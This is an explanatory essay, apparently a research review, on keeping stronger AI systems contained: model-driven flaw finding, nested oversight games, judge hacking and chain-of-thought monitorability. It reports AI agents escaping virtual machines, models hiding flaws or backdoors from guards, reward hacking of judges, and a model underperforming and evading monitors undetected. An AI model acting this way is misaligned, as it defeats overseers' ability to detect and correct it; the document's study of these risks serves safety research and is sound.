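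Mythos also found little in curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks. Its search led to only one confirmed security flaw, of low severity. Curl is far smaller than Firefox and programmers have been examining it since the 1990s, so it may have few flaws left that a model like Mythos can find. That is encouraging for a developer who can keep the sandbox's code small, but it doesn't rule out flaws that only a stronger model would notice.

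### A pool of 1,000 flaws

A simple example shows why it matters which flaws each model finds. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. A weaker model can find 300 of them, and a stronger model can find those 300 and 300 more.

If the defender scans with the weaker model and fixes everything it reports, an attacker with the stronger model can still find 300 flaws. If the defender gets the stronger model first and fixes what it reports, the attacker finds none. The other 400 flaws remain, but they matter only once someone has an even better model. Under these assumptions, scanning again with the same model finds nothing new, and security depends almost entirely on who gets to use each new model first.

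Suppose instead that the weaker model has a 30% chance of finding any given flaw and the stronger one has a 60% chance, regardless of what other searches have found. A scan with the weaker model leaves 700 flaws, and an attacker with the stronger model finds 420 of them. A scan with the stronger model leaves 400, and an attacker with an equally good model finds 240 of them. Even an attacker with the weaker model would find 120.

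| Defender's scan | Flaws a stronger attacker finds, if the models' finds are nested | Flaws a stronger attacker finds, if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, once | 300 | 420 |
| Stronger model, once | 0 | 240 |
| Stronger model, five times | 0 | about 6 |

Independence is worse for the defender at first, since having the best model gives no guarantee. But it makes repeated scans useful, because each one removes 60% of the remaining flaws, including ones the same model missed before. Five scans reduce the pool from 1,000 to about 10. In the nested case, the 400 hardest flaws remain no matter how many scans are run.

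Real models probably fall somewhere between the two. Repeated runs of one model can turn up different flaws, so there is some luck involved, but some flaws are probably also beyond a given model however often it tries. A developer could learn more by giving both models the same version of the code before fixing anything. If the searches were independent, about 180 flaws (30% of 600) would appear in both lists, and the developer could estimate the whole pool as

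$$\frac{300 \times 600}{180} = 1{,}000.$$

Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. But it fails in the nested case, where all 300 flaws found by the weaker model also appear in the stronger model's list. The estimate would be 300 × 600 / 300, or 600, and the developer would conclude that the stronger model had found every flaw, when 400 remained that neither model could find.

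The nested case also says something about the margin. Say that A is at 100 on the capability scale used earlier, and that the flaws A cannot find are spread at random between 100 and 200. With $k$ such flaws, the easiest one lies on average at

$$100 + \frac{100}{k+1}.$$

If 700 flaws remain, the easiest is barely above A's level, at about 100.1, and nearly any improvement in the attacker is enough to find it. If four remain, the easiest is at 120 on average, and if only one remains it is at 150. Thus fixing hundreds of flaws in a large program may buy almost no margin, while the same thoroughness in a very small program could buy a lot. (This assumes that one flaw is enough. An attacker on Firefox usually needs one for each layer of defence, which gives the defender more margin.)

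Fixes can also add flaws. Suppose one fix in 20 introduces a new flaw, and the new flaws are as hard to find as the old ones. Fixing 600 flaws would then create 30 new ones, of which the stronger model could find 18. Fixing those 18 would create about one more. This error rate slows the defender very little, because the number of findable flaws keeps shrinking as long as each fix adds fewer than one findable flaw on average.

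New features are more of a problem because they add new flaws. If programmers add 20 flaws a month and the stronger model can find 12 of them, a defender who scans monthly has up to 12 findable flaws just before each scan, however well it cleaned up the old code. Scanning each change before release would close this gap in the nested case. Mozilla said in its account of the Mythos work that it planned to scan patches as programmers submit them.

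### Whether bugs run out

Mozilla has claimed that defenders will be able to find all the flaws. For that to be true, the number of flaws must be finite, available models must be able to recognise every kind of flaw, and defenders must find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. On the second condition, Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said in remarks quoted by SecurityWeek that he does not expect future models to discover entirely new forms of vulnerability that people cannot currently comprehend.

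The Firefox 159 fixes fit his view. Of the 167 flaws, 97 were "use-after-free" errors, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up. Programmers have known about this kind of error for decades. But Mozilla rates bugs largely by the crash symptoms that a memory-checking tool reports, and a search that relies on known symptoms will mostly find known kinds of flaw. Such a tool would not have flagged Spectre, because Spectre involves no illegal memory access visible to the program itself.

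Long before AI could find software flaws, security researchers argued about whether a program's flaws run out. Eric Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, examined records of vulnerabilities in several operating systems and found no clear sign that the rate of discovery fell over time. If a program has so many flaws that removing some makes little difference, an attacker is unlikely to have found the particular one that a defender fixes. Publishing the fix also shows attackers where to look before some users have installed it. Rescorla therefore doubted that all the effort spent on finding flaws was worthwhile.

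Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine*, a study of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years and 15 versions. To avoid one problem with overall counts, they worked out when each flaw had entered the code and looked separately at the flaws present at the start of the study, which made up 62% of those reported. People found these old flaws at a falling rate, as one would expect if they were running out. But the decline was slow. The median lifetime of an old flaw was at least 2.6 years, even though OpenBSD's developers were known for auditing their code unusually carefully.

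Neither study can settle Mozilla's claim, because a discovery rate depends on the searchers as well as on the software. In the nested example, the weaker model's rate drops to zero once the defender has fixed its 300 flaws, just as it would if the program had no flaws left, but the stronger model then finds 300 more. Similarly, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox throughout 2025, and that steady rate gave no reason to expect that it would soon fix 423 in a month.

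The evidence for Mozilla's claim would be stronger if each more capable model found fewer flaws than the last in the same code, with the same tools and effort. The fall from 180 high-severity flaws to 81 might be the start of such a trend, but differences between the two searches could explain it equally well. After the Mythos scans, Mozilla said it had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs. Its claim is therefore a forecast, and the November search showed that it had not yet come true.

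### When both sides search harder

AI also helps attackers search for flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argue that when attackers and defenders both invest more, this can favour attack at first and defence later. Software vulnerabilities are one of their main examples.

A small version of the argument uses a program with ten flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with the same probability $p$, independently, and the attacker wins if it finds at least one that the defender missed. Its chance of winning is

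$$1 - \big(1 - p(1-p)\big)^{10}.$$

If both sides search so little that $p$ is 1%, the attacker wins about 10% of the time, because it rarely finds anything. When $p$ is 50%, it wins 94% of the time. When $p$ is 99%, it again wins only about 10% of the time, because the defender has nearly always found the same flaw. More searching by both sides therefore makes the program less safe until $p$ reaches 50%, and safer after that.

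A defender that has found nearly all the flaws is in a stronger position than this symmetry suggests. If the defender finds and fixes 99% of flaws, even an attacker that can find every flaw wins only about 10% of the time, because usually no flaws remain. This is the best argument for hardening software against a far more capable system, since even a very large lead in ability doesn't help an attacker when the program has no flaws.

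But a defender has to find nearly every flaw. If the software has 1,000 flaws instead of ten, a defender who finds 99% of them still leaves about ten, and the strong attacker almost always wins. A small sandbox might have ten flaws and a browser closer to 1,000.

The 99% must also refer to all flaws, not just those that existing models can recognise. If models' abilities are nested, so that a stronger model can find every flaw a weaker one can and some that the weaker one never could, spending more on the same model won't get the defender past that model's limit. The defender then reaches the favourable phase only with better models, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument does not guarantee that defenders will get those first.

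A developer can often arrange this for its own systems, since it has a new model before anyone else does. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to help secure the infrastructure it uses to train its models. In controlled tests, agents running GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several vulnerabilities to escape isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI used the results to patch software and tighten network restrictions. This is close to what the developer in the earlier example does with model A.

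Using the strongest model first is harder when the sandbox must contain that model. Mozilla could scan Firefox with Mythos because Mythos was not the attacker Mozilla was worried about. To remove every flaw that B can find, the developer may have to let B search for them, and B must then run in a sandbox that only A has tested. The developer could limit the risk by giving B a copy of the code but no way to run anything, though Mozilla's experience suggests that models find fewer real flaws this way.

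B might also leave a flaw unreported, as A could. The developer could check for this by putting old flaws back into the code and seeing whether B reports them. But the developer can only put back flaws it already knows about, and B could report all of those and still hide one that only B can find.

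## Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

Since the developer can't rely on B's own reports, it needs A to check those reports and everything else B does. How well this works depends on how often a weaker system catches a stronger one.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and a controlled system that tries to get past it, and had language models of different strengths play both sides. They used the results to study *nested oversight*, a chain in which each trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next checker. In the sandbox example, A would guard B, and B, once trusted, would guard C.

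### Scoring the players

The scoring system comes from chess. An Elo rating is a score from which anyone can calculate the chance that one player beats another. If the guard's rating is $E_G$ and the controlled system's is $E_H$, the guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

The guard's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. It wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 24% when it is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

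Each model had two ratings in each game, one as guard and one as controlled system, because a model may be better at catching others than at escaping notice. Engels and colleagues measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

They expected skill at a task to depend on general capability in a particular way. A model below some level $g_1$ can hardly play at all, so its task rating is flat. Above $g_1$ the rating rises in a straight line. From a higher level $g_2$ onwards, the model already plays as well as the game allows, and extra capability adds nothing. In symbols, a model with general rating $g$ has the task rating

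$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + m(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

where the slope $m$ is the number of task points that a model gains for each point of general capability.

Engels and colleagues tested this curve on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can force a win. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the predicted curve, levelling off once the models had found the winning strategy.

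A developer wants the controlled system on the upper flat part of the curve, where becoming smarter doesn't help it. For example, no superintelligence can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, and a sound proof about the sandbox's kernel limits attackers in the same way. But most oversight probably has no such ceiling within reach, and Engels and colleagues assumed no ceiling when they projected their results to stronger models.

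### Four games

In Mafia, five villagers act as guards and a sixth player is secretly the mafia. Each night the mafia eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors talk and vote to remove a suspect. The mafia wins if it survives until only one villager is left. More capable models did better in both roles, but their skill at finding the mafia rose faster than their skill at hiding as the mafia.

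In Debate, the guard is a judge that decides which of two models is right after they argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. More capable judges were more accurate on three of the four sets of questions, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. This makes sense, because a more capable debater also makes a better case when it is arguing for the truth. On the fourth set, general capability made little difference to either side.

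In Backdoor Code, the controlled system must alter a short program so that it passes its usual tests but gives a wrong result on one chosen input. The guard then reads the program five times, and the majority verdict counts. More capable models won more often as the controlled system because they were more likely to produce a change that worked. They were no better at hiding their changes.

Wargames is a role-play about a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI system that tries to gain trust and escape, and another plays the monitor that tries to stop it. A third, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates events over five simulated months and then decides whether the AI escaped. More capable models did better as the monitor, but only about as well as weaker models when playing the AI trying to escape.

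Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the final controlled system were 400 general points above the first guard. They assumed the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Guards, as general capability rises | Controlled systems, as general capability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | improve | stay about the same | 51.7% |
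| Mafia | improve faster | improve | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | improve slightly | improve a lot | 10.0% |
| Wargames | improve | stay about the same | 9.4% |

Debate's higher success rate of 51.7% is barely above chance, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other three games, a guard that acts at random almost never wins, and the actual guards fail in more than 85% of cases. By comparison, Engels and colleagues note that US nuclear regulators want the chance of serious damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000 per year.

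### What the slopes imply

Suppose that the guard has general capability $g$ and the controlled system is $d$ points more capable. On the sloping part of both curves, the guard's lead in task rating is

$$(a_G - a_H) + (m_G - m_H)\,g - m_H d,$$

where $a_G$ and $a_H$ are the heights of the two lines at $g = 0$, and $m_G$ and $m_H$ are their slopes.

If the guard's slope is steeper, the guard performs better against the controlled system whenever both models improve by the same amount, so a developer that upgrades its guard with each generation ends up safer. In Backdoor Code, the controlled system's slope is steeper, so the guard performs worse with each generation even if the capability gap between the models doesn't widen.

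The effect of the gap $d$ is proportional to the controlled system's slope. If that slope is close to zero, as in Debate and Wargames, widening the gap barely hurts the guard's chances, and the outcome depends almost entirely on how capable the guard is. The low figure for Wargames is then probably due more to the game being hard for weak guards than to the gap. This complicates the idea that a guard's margin depends mainly on how far the controlled system is ahead of it.

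Engels and colleagues suggest choosing oversight tasks where the guard starts with an advantage and where guards improve faster than the systems they watch. The developer has some influence over this, for instance by requiring the watched system to write short, simple programs, which should make the guard's job easier without making the guard smarter.

### Chains of guards

Suppose A has a general rating of 1,000, the developer eventually wants to oversee a model rated 1,400, and both slopes are 1. The task gives a guard a 400-point head start over an equally capable controlled system. This cancels the gap between A and the stronger model, so their task ratings are equal and A succeeds 50% of the time if it oversees the model directly.

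Now suppose the developer first trains a model rated 1,200. A is only 200 general points behind this model, so A has a 200-point lead at the task and succeeds 76% of the time. The 1,200 model then becomes the guard and has the same 200-point lead over the 1,400 model at the task. The chance that both steps succeed is 0.76 × 0.76, about 58%.

With $n$ equal steps, each guard has a lead of $400 - 400/n$, and the chance that every step succeeds is

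$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{\,1/n - 1}\right)^{-n}.$$

| Steps | Guard's lead at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 360 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Using two steps instead of one helps because it halves the gap each guard faces. Going from three steps to four makes each step less than three percentage points more likely to succeed, which doesn't make up for adding another step that can fail. However small the steps become, a guard's lead never exceeds the 400-point head start, so no step succeeds more than 91% of the time, and a long enough chain will almost certainly fail somewhere.

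The head start largely determines whether a chain is worthwhile. Without one, A has a 9% chance of overseeing the 1,400 model directly, and a two-step chain reduces this to 6%, because each guard is weaker at the task than the model it checks and both guards must succeed. But if the gap is 1,500 points and the head start is 1,000, direct oversight succeeds about 5% of the time, while a nine-step chain succeeds about 93% of the time.

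In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the capability gap because guards become relatively stronger further up the chain. In Backdoor Code, however, guards start ahead but controlled systems overtake them, so two steps are best for some gaps and one step is best for very large ones. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success generally falls as the final model becomes more capable.

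Nested oversight also requires the developer to trust each model before using it to guard the next. In the calculation, once a guard wins, the model it was checking becomes trustworthy enough to take over as guard. But if model A catches model B hiding a backdoor, the developer learns that B is dangerous and still has no trustworthy B. It has to retrain B or start again, then find out whether the new B is honest or only better at hiding. The four games measure detection, but the chain also needs a way to correct the problems a guard finds. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), the hope that AI systems can help align their successors also depends on small capability gaps.

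### How far to trust the estimates

The 14 models in the experiments had Chatbot Arena ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points. All four headline figures are for a 400-point gap, so they extend the fitted lines beyond the data. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest models did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest guards. The 10% estimate for the guard could be right for a larger gap, but nobody observed a rate close to that.

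Chat ratings are also a rough measure of capability. People vote for answers they like, so a model could gain points by being pleasant to talk to without getting better at finding a backdoor.

The models were told to deceive or escape, and a system that had learned to deceive during training might be much better at it. But a model that describes a clever escape may be unable to carry one out. In Wargames, the narrator kept inventing the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, whom the AI tried to manipulate in 12% of the games. Models of all strengths also used similar strategies. More capable AIs may have gained little because the narrator's habits affected the outcome more than the AIs' plans did.

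The tasks are also simple. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and each sat in one short program, while a real attacker could spread a change over many files. Detection also looked less reliable in a different test of Mafia. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao (2026) had GPT-4o play 35 games and asked GPT-4 Turbo to identify the mafia from the transcripts. GPT-4 Turbo was less accurate on these games than on games between people. Kao concludes that the models deceive more effectively than people, although the AI players may also have been harder to tell apart because they sounded alike.

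Finally, Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step, which is correct only if the steps are independent. In the two-step example, where each step succeeds 76% of the time, multiplying gives a 58% chance that both succeed, but the true figure could be anywhere from 52% to 76%. It is higher than 58% if the same hard cases defeat both guards, because the failures overlap. It could also be lower if a small fault in B that A overlooks makes B a poor guard for C.

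These limits don't all bias the estimates in the same direction. The experiments are better evidence about which factors matter, such as the slopes and the head start, than about how likely a real guard is to fail. Engels and colleagues suggest, however, that more realistic versions of the experiments could be used to estimate a control half-life, the time it takes for the chance of still having control to fall to one half.

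### Newer models and human judges

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the four games with 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from studies of debate, which have used much stronger models than the original games did.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and also played a critic that could agree or disagree with it, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with a version in which the judge heard only the proposer's defence. Adding the critic raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three pairs, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. These pairs included Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge.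 In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

The critic helped where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result shows that a capability gap can help the guard if one of the stronger systems is working for it. The developer could therefore use a copy of B to criticise B. This would help only if the copies do not cooperate to mislead A, a possibility that Engels and colleagues left out of their version of Debate.

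Debate may also not be the best format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a more cooperative procedure, using weak judges such as GPT-4o mini. The more cooperative procedure was more accurate in 10 of 12 conditions.

Debate seems to help people too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose the correct one of two statements 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer. The starting figure is below 50% partly because, by design, about half the participants began with a mistaken view of the topic. Even after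 the debate, participants did only moderately better than guessing.

A chain of AI guards would depend on AI judges, which had mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debate, though that fall could be due to chance. Adding judges to a panel did not improve accuracy for AI judges, but it did for people, whose panels reached 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence.

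The benefit people get from working with a model may also shrink as models improve. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They found that these people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not. In a new experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

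### When the guard also trains the system

So far, the controlled system has had no chance to practise getting past the system that monitors it. But developers increasingly use one model to grade another during training, which gives the trained model thousands of chances to learn what the grader will accept.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. The judge never saw the correct answers and stayed fixed during training. The two models started out about equally good at the problems, but the trained model soon became better. Then it learned to win approval for wrong answers. Its accuracy fell while the judge's marks kept rising, and a developer without an answer key would have seen only the marks.

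Adding a critic made the judge reliable for much longer. The trained model reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers graded answers against the answer key. It also kept most of its gains as training continued. The judge failed sooner when the researchers stopped it from reasoning at length, but another round of argument nearly offset the loss.

The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it learned to overwhelm the judge with long criticisms and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will fool the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Their limit of up to 150 words worked on mathematics problems with definite answers, but it would seriously handicap a critic that had to explain a subtle flaw in the sandbox.

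Kenton and colleagues hold that this problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether the gap in ability between judge and model matters more than the judge's own ability. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics with several judges. In one comparison, a judge with 3 billion weights had a bigger lead over the model it was grading than a judge with 7 billion weights had over the other model. If the gap were decisive, the smaller judge should have taken at least as long to fool. But after about 26 training steps, it was accepting half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected, while the larger judge took 90 steps to reach that point.

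Across all 12 combinations, judges that started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones later accepted fewer wrong answers. This resembles the pattern in Debate, where the guard's own capability matters more than the capability gap. The result is weak evidence about guarding superintelligence, because nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as capable as the models they graded, and 12 combinations were too few to separate the effect of the judge's capability from that of the gap statistically.

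### A guard that reads the system's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, gives a weaker monitor a large advantage, because the monitor doesn't have to work out what a stronger system is planning if the system has written the plan down. In the Elo framework, readable reasoning adds to the guard's head start.

That advantage shrank between two recent generations of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor reliably than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid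 detection, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them in sabotage tasks.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it pushed the model to evade monitoring. But according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the system card also reports a decline in OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as its predecessor for more serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if the flags depend partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

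A more capable monitor can't fully solve this problem, because it can't find information that the text doesn't contain. Suppose readable reasoning provided half of the 400-point head start in the earlier example. Losing it would cut the best possible chain's success rate from 58% to 25%, even if the general capabilities of the guards and the models they oversee stayed the same. Nobody has converted the Astra results into Elo points, so the real loss could be much smaller or larger.

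Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI has nevertheless extended misalignment monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, as an additional layer behind the model's own alignment. It says developers also need ways to check a model that don't depend on reading its reasoning.

According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were more worried about the precedent set by Astra's new architecture than about Astra itself. They feared that other companies would copy and extend the architecture until people couldn't read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, worried that OpenAI's rivals might go further in this direction even if OpenAI doesn't, and he urged its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work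 on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

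## Whether AI labour speeds protection as much as capability

A developer has to keep strengthening the sandbox and its guards for them to hold against each new model. The helper is supposed to do most of that work, but the developer can also use it to help build the next model. AI labour then raises both the strength of the protections and the attack level, and the margin grows or shrinks depending on which rises faster.

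### A simple model of the margin

Suppose the sandbox has a margin of three capability doublings, so it holds until some system is eight times as capable as the current one. Capability doubles every $T_c$ months. Hardening doubles the attack level that the sandbox can withstand every $T_p$ months. If protection is the slower of the two, a margin of $M$ doublings lasts

$$L = \frac{M}{1/T_c - 1/T_p}$$

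months. With capability doubling every 4 months and protection every 6, the margin shrinks by 1/4 − 1/6, or one twelfth of a doubling, each month. It lasts 36 months. (With no hardening at all it would last 12.)

| Capability doubles every | Protection doubles every | The margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 36 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 2 months | 3 months | 18 months |
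| 2 months | 2 months | indefinitely |

If AI research cuts capability's doubling time to 2 months and protection does not speed up, the margin lasts only 9 months. Even if AI doubles the speed of both, the margin lasts half as long as before. Capability still doubles nine times before the sandbox fails, but people have half the time to understand each new model and decide what to do about it. To stop the margin from shrinking, AI would have to triple the speed of protective work while doubling the speed of capability work.

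The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly says in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that, at every stage, the feedback loop in which AI improves safety must outpace or restrain the loop in which AI improves capability.

The model's weakest assumption is that protection has a doubling time at all. People have measured doubling times for some AI capabilities, but nobody has a comparable scale for protection. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that there is no fixed rate for converting progress in one field into progress in the other. People need to have solved alignment for a given level of capability by the time that level arrives. The solution might come all at once or not at all, in which case a smooth curve would be a poor guide.

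### What each kind of work has to wait for

AI can speed up a project only as far as the parts it can't do allow. If people must still do a fraction $h$ of the work, and AI does the rest $s$ times faster than they did, the whole project goes

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Say that AI works 20 times faster than people. A project in which people still do 5% of the work speeds up about tenfold, while one in which they do 20% speeds up about fourfold. If capability research were the first kind and protective research the second, and if faster research meant proportionally faster progress, the 36-month margin would last less than two months.

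Protective work could well need more human input than capability research, because somebody has to decide whether to trust the result. But capability research has a bottleneck too, because testing an idea may take a large training run and adding AI researchers doesn't give a developer more chips. In his essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt expects extra thinking, as opposed to extra computing power, to help work on keeping AI trustworthy enough for people to defer to more than it helps capability research. If he is right, the safety tax should fall as AI labour becomes plentiful.

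### When the safety tax peaks

In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues that the safety tax will be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and lower before and after. He says he is not very confident of this and offers it partly to start a discussion.

He expects the tax to be low at first because systems about as good as people at research and strategy have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build an independent power base. Setting up a rival AI laboratory in secret would take too much computing power, and hiding inside an existing one would require them to keep a large informational advantage over a company that is looking for them.

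This seems right for a single system but less so for the workforce a company would run. Even systems no smarter than top experts could work much faster than people, and a company could run many copies. The argument also depends on the company being able to see what its systems are doing. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is already harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which removes some of the informational advantage that Cotton-Barratt assumes companies will have.

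He argues that automation will be uneven in the middle period. Today, people automate every field at human speed, so none can get far ahead of the others. A strong superintelligence could probably automate any field, and progress would then depend on where people chose to use computing power. In between, AI may be superhuman at some kinds of research and mediocre at others. He acknowledges that this could favour safety as easily as capability, so he offers two further reasons to expect capability to come first.

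One reason AI labour may speed capability more than protection is that capability research has better metrics. A developer can easily measure whether a model has become better at mathematics, and can have AI try thousands of changes and keep those that raise the score. Few measures of safety are as good, though AI has already used some to improve models. Cotton-Barratt suspects that systems with a deep enough understanding of a field could do without metrics.

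His other reason is that recognising a safer direction for research may take a kind of philosophical competence that capability research does not need. He expects AI to have this competence by the time it approaches strong superintelligence. A commenter, Will Aldred, was less hopeful and put the chance at 30% or 40% that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. He noted that OpenAI's o1 model had improved much more in subjects with clear answers, such as calculus, than in writing.

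Cotton-Barratt replied that safety requires only a weaker competence. A system must reason well about questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test, such as whether a planned AI would do something that well-informed people would regard as terrible. Developers could train this skill on small problems whose answers they know. That might work, but they would have to hope that the skill carried over to the questions they care about, where they can't check the system's answers.

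Finally, Cotton-Barratt argues that the tax falls again as AI approaches strong superintelligence. He reasons that it must be possible to build a mind that does mostly safe thinking, and that by then moderately superintelligent systems will have worked out much of the theory and had a lot of practice. The dangers will also be clearer to everyone, so rivals should find it easier to agree to a high tax. He grants that a new kind of AI could make the old methods obsolete, but thinks some general lessons would carry over.

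This is the weakest part of the argument, because a safe mind may be possible but much harder to find than an unsafe one. The argument also applies only if people get through the middle period with their safety research intact. Otherwise, later systems would be built with bad safety methods or none.

### Handing over early

If the middle period is the most dangerous, a developer might want AI systems to take over the safety work before that period begins. Greenblatt proposes something close to this. He would hand over the safety work once AI is slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate it, and would also let the AI deal with outside threats and make strategic decisions.

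He also thinks weaker systems, which are easier to check, are less likely to be *scheming*, or covertly working towards aims of their own. He doesn't think the greater speed of smarter systems would justify the risk of using them. A smarter system might do the work 500 times faster than people instead of 20 times, but people would already have spent at least a few months preparing the handover, so the extra speed would save little time. The weaker systems could also decide for themselves whether to hand over to a more capable one, after far more analysis than people would have time for.

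The hope that each generation of AI will improve the next one's alignment draws heavily on AI researcher Paul Christiano's idea of a basin of corrigibility. A corrigible AI system accepts correction from people and helps them with it, and a system that was corrigible enough would help people make it more so. Greenblatt also requires the system to be wise and competent enough to avoid disastrous choices, and to pass these qualities on to its successors in a stronger form than ordinary capability work would give them. A perfectly obedient system could still fail by advising people to build the next model too soon.

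He suggests aiming for systems that match top human experts in safety research and judgement, and that stay aligned while doing work that would take people decades. He guesses that most of the difficulty lies in meeting that standard for even a month, since systems that did so could help extend that period.

Companies may not build such systems by default, because customers pay more for some skills than for others. Greenblatt would therefore put extra effort into making AI good at messy conceptual research and at decisions that get little feedback. He worries that the required skills might arrive too late. The work may need systems that can learn from as few examples as a human expert does. Such systems could train on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime and might quickly become very superhuman, in which case none would stay only slightly above the minimum the work requires for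 long.

Greenblatt's estimate of a better than 90% chance of success with about a month of lead time assumes a good start, meaning that the first systems are not scheming and do good work even on tasks that people cannot check. The developer would test for this, and Greenblatt mostly assumes that it has already dealt with anything that could make the tests misleading, such as poisoned training data or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. If a developer had an even chance of a good start, its chance of success by this route would be about 45%. The month also isn't meant to cover the whole safety tax, because he expects the systems to gain more time as they go.

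Greenblatt thinks a rushed handover would carry huge risks, and that more time for safety work would be much better. But if a developer has very little time and can't get more, he thinks its best strategy is probably a rushed handover to systems only slightly above the minimum.

### What AI researchers have done so far

The most encouraging evidence that AI labour can speed up safety work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of language models. The behaviours included deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

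For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper on it. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the trained model on several standard tests. The agents shared their results and tried again, typically making about 150 attempts.

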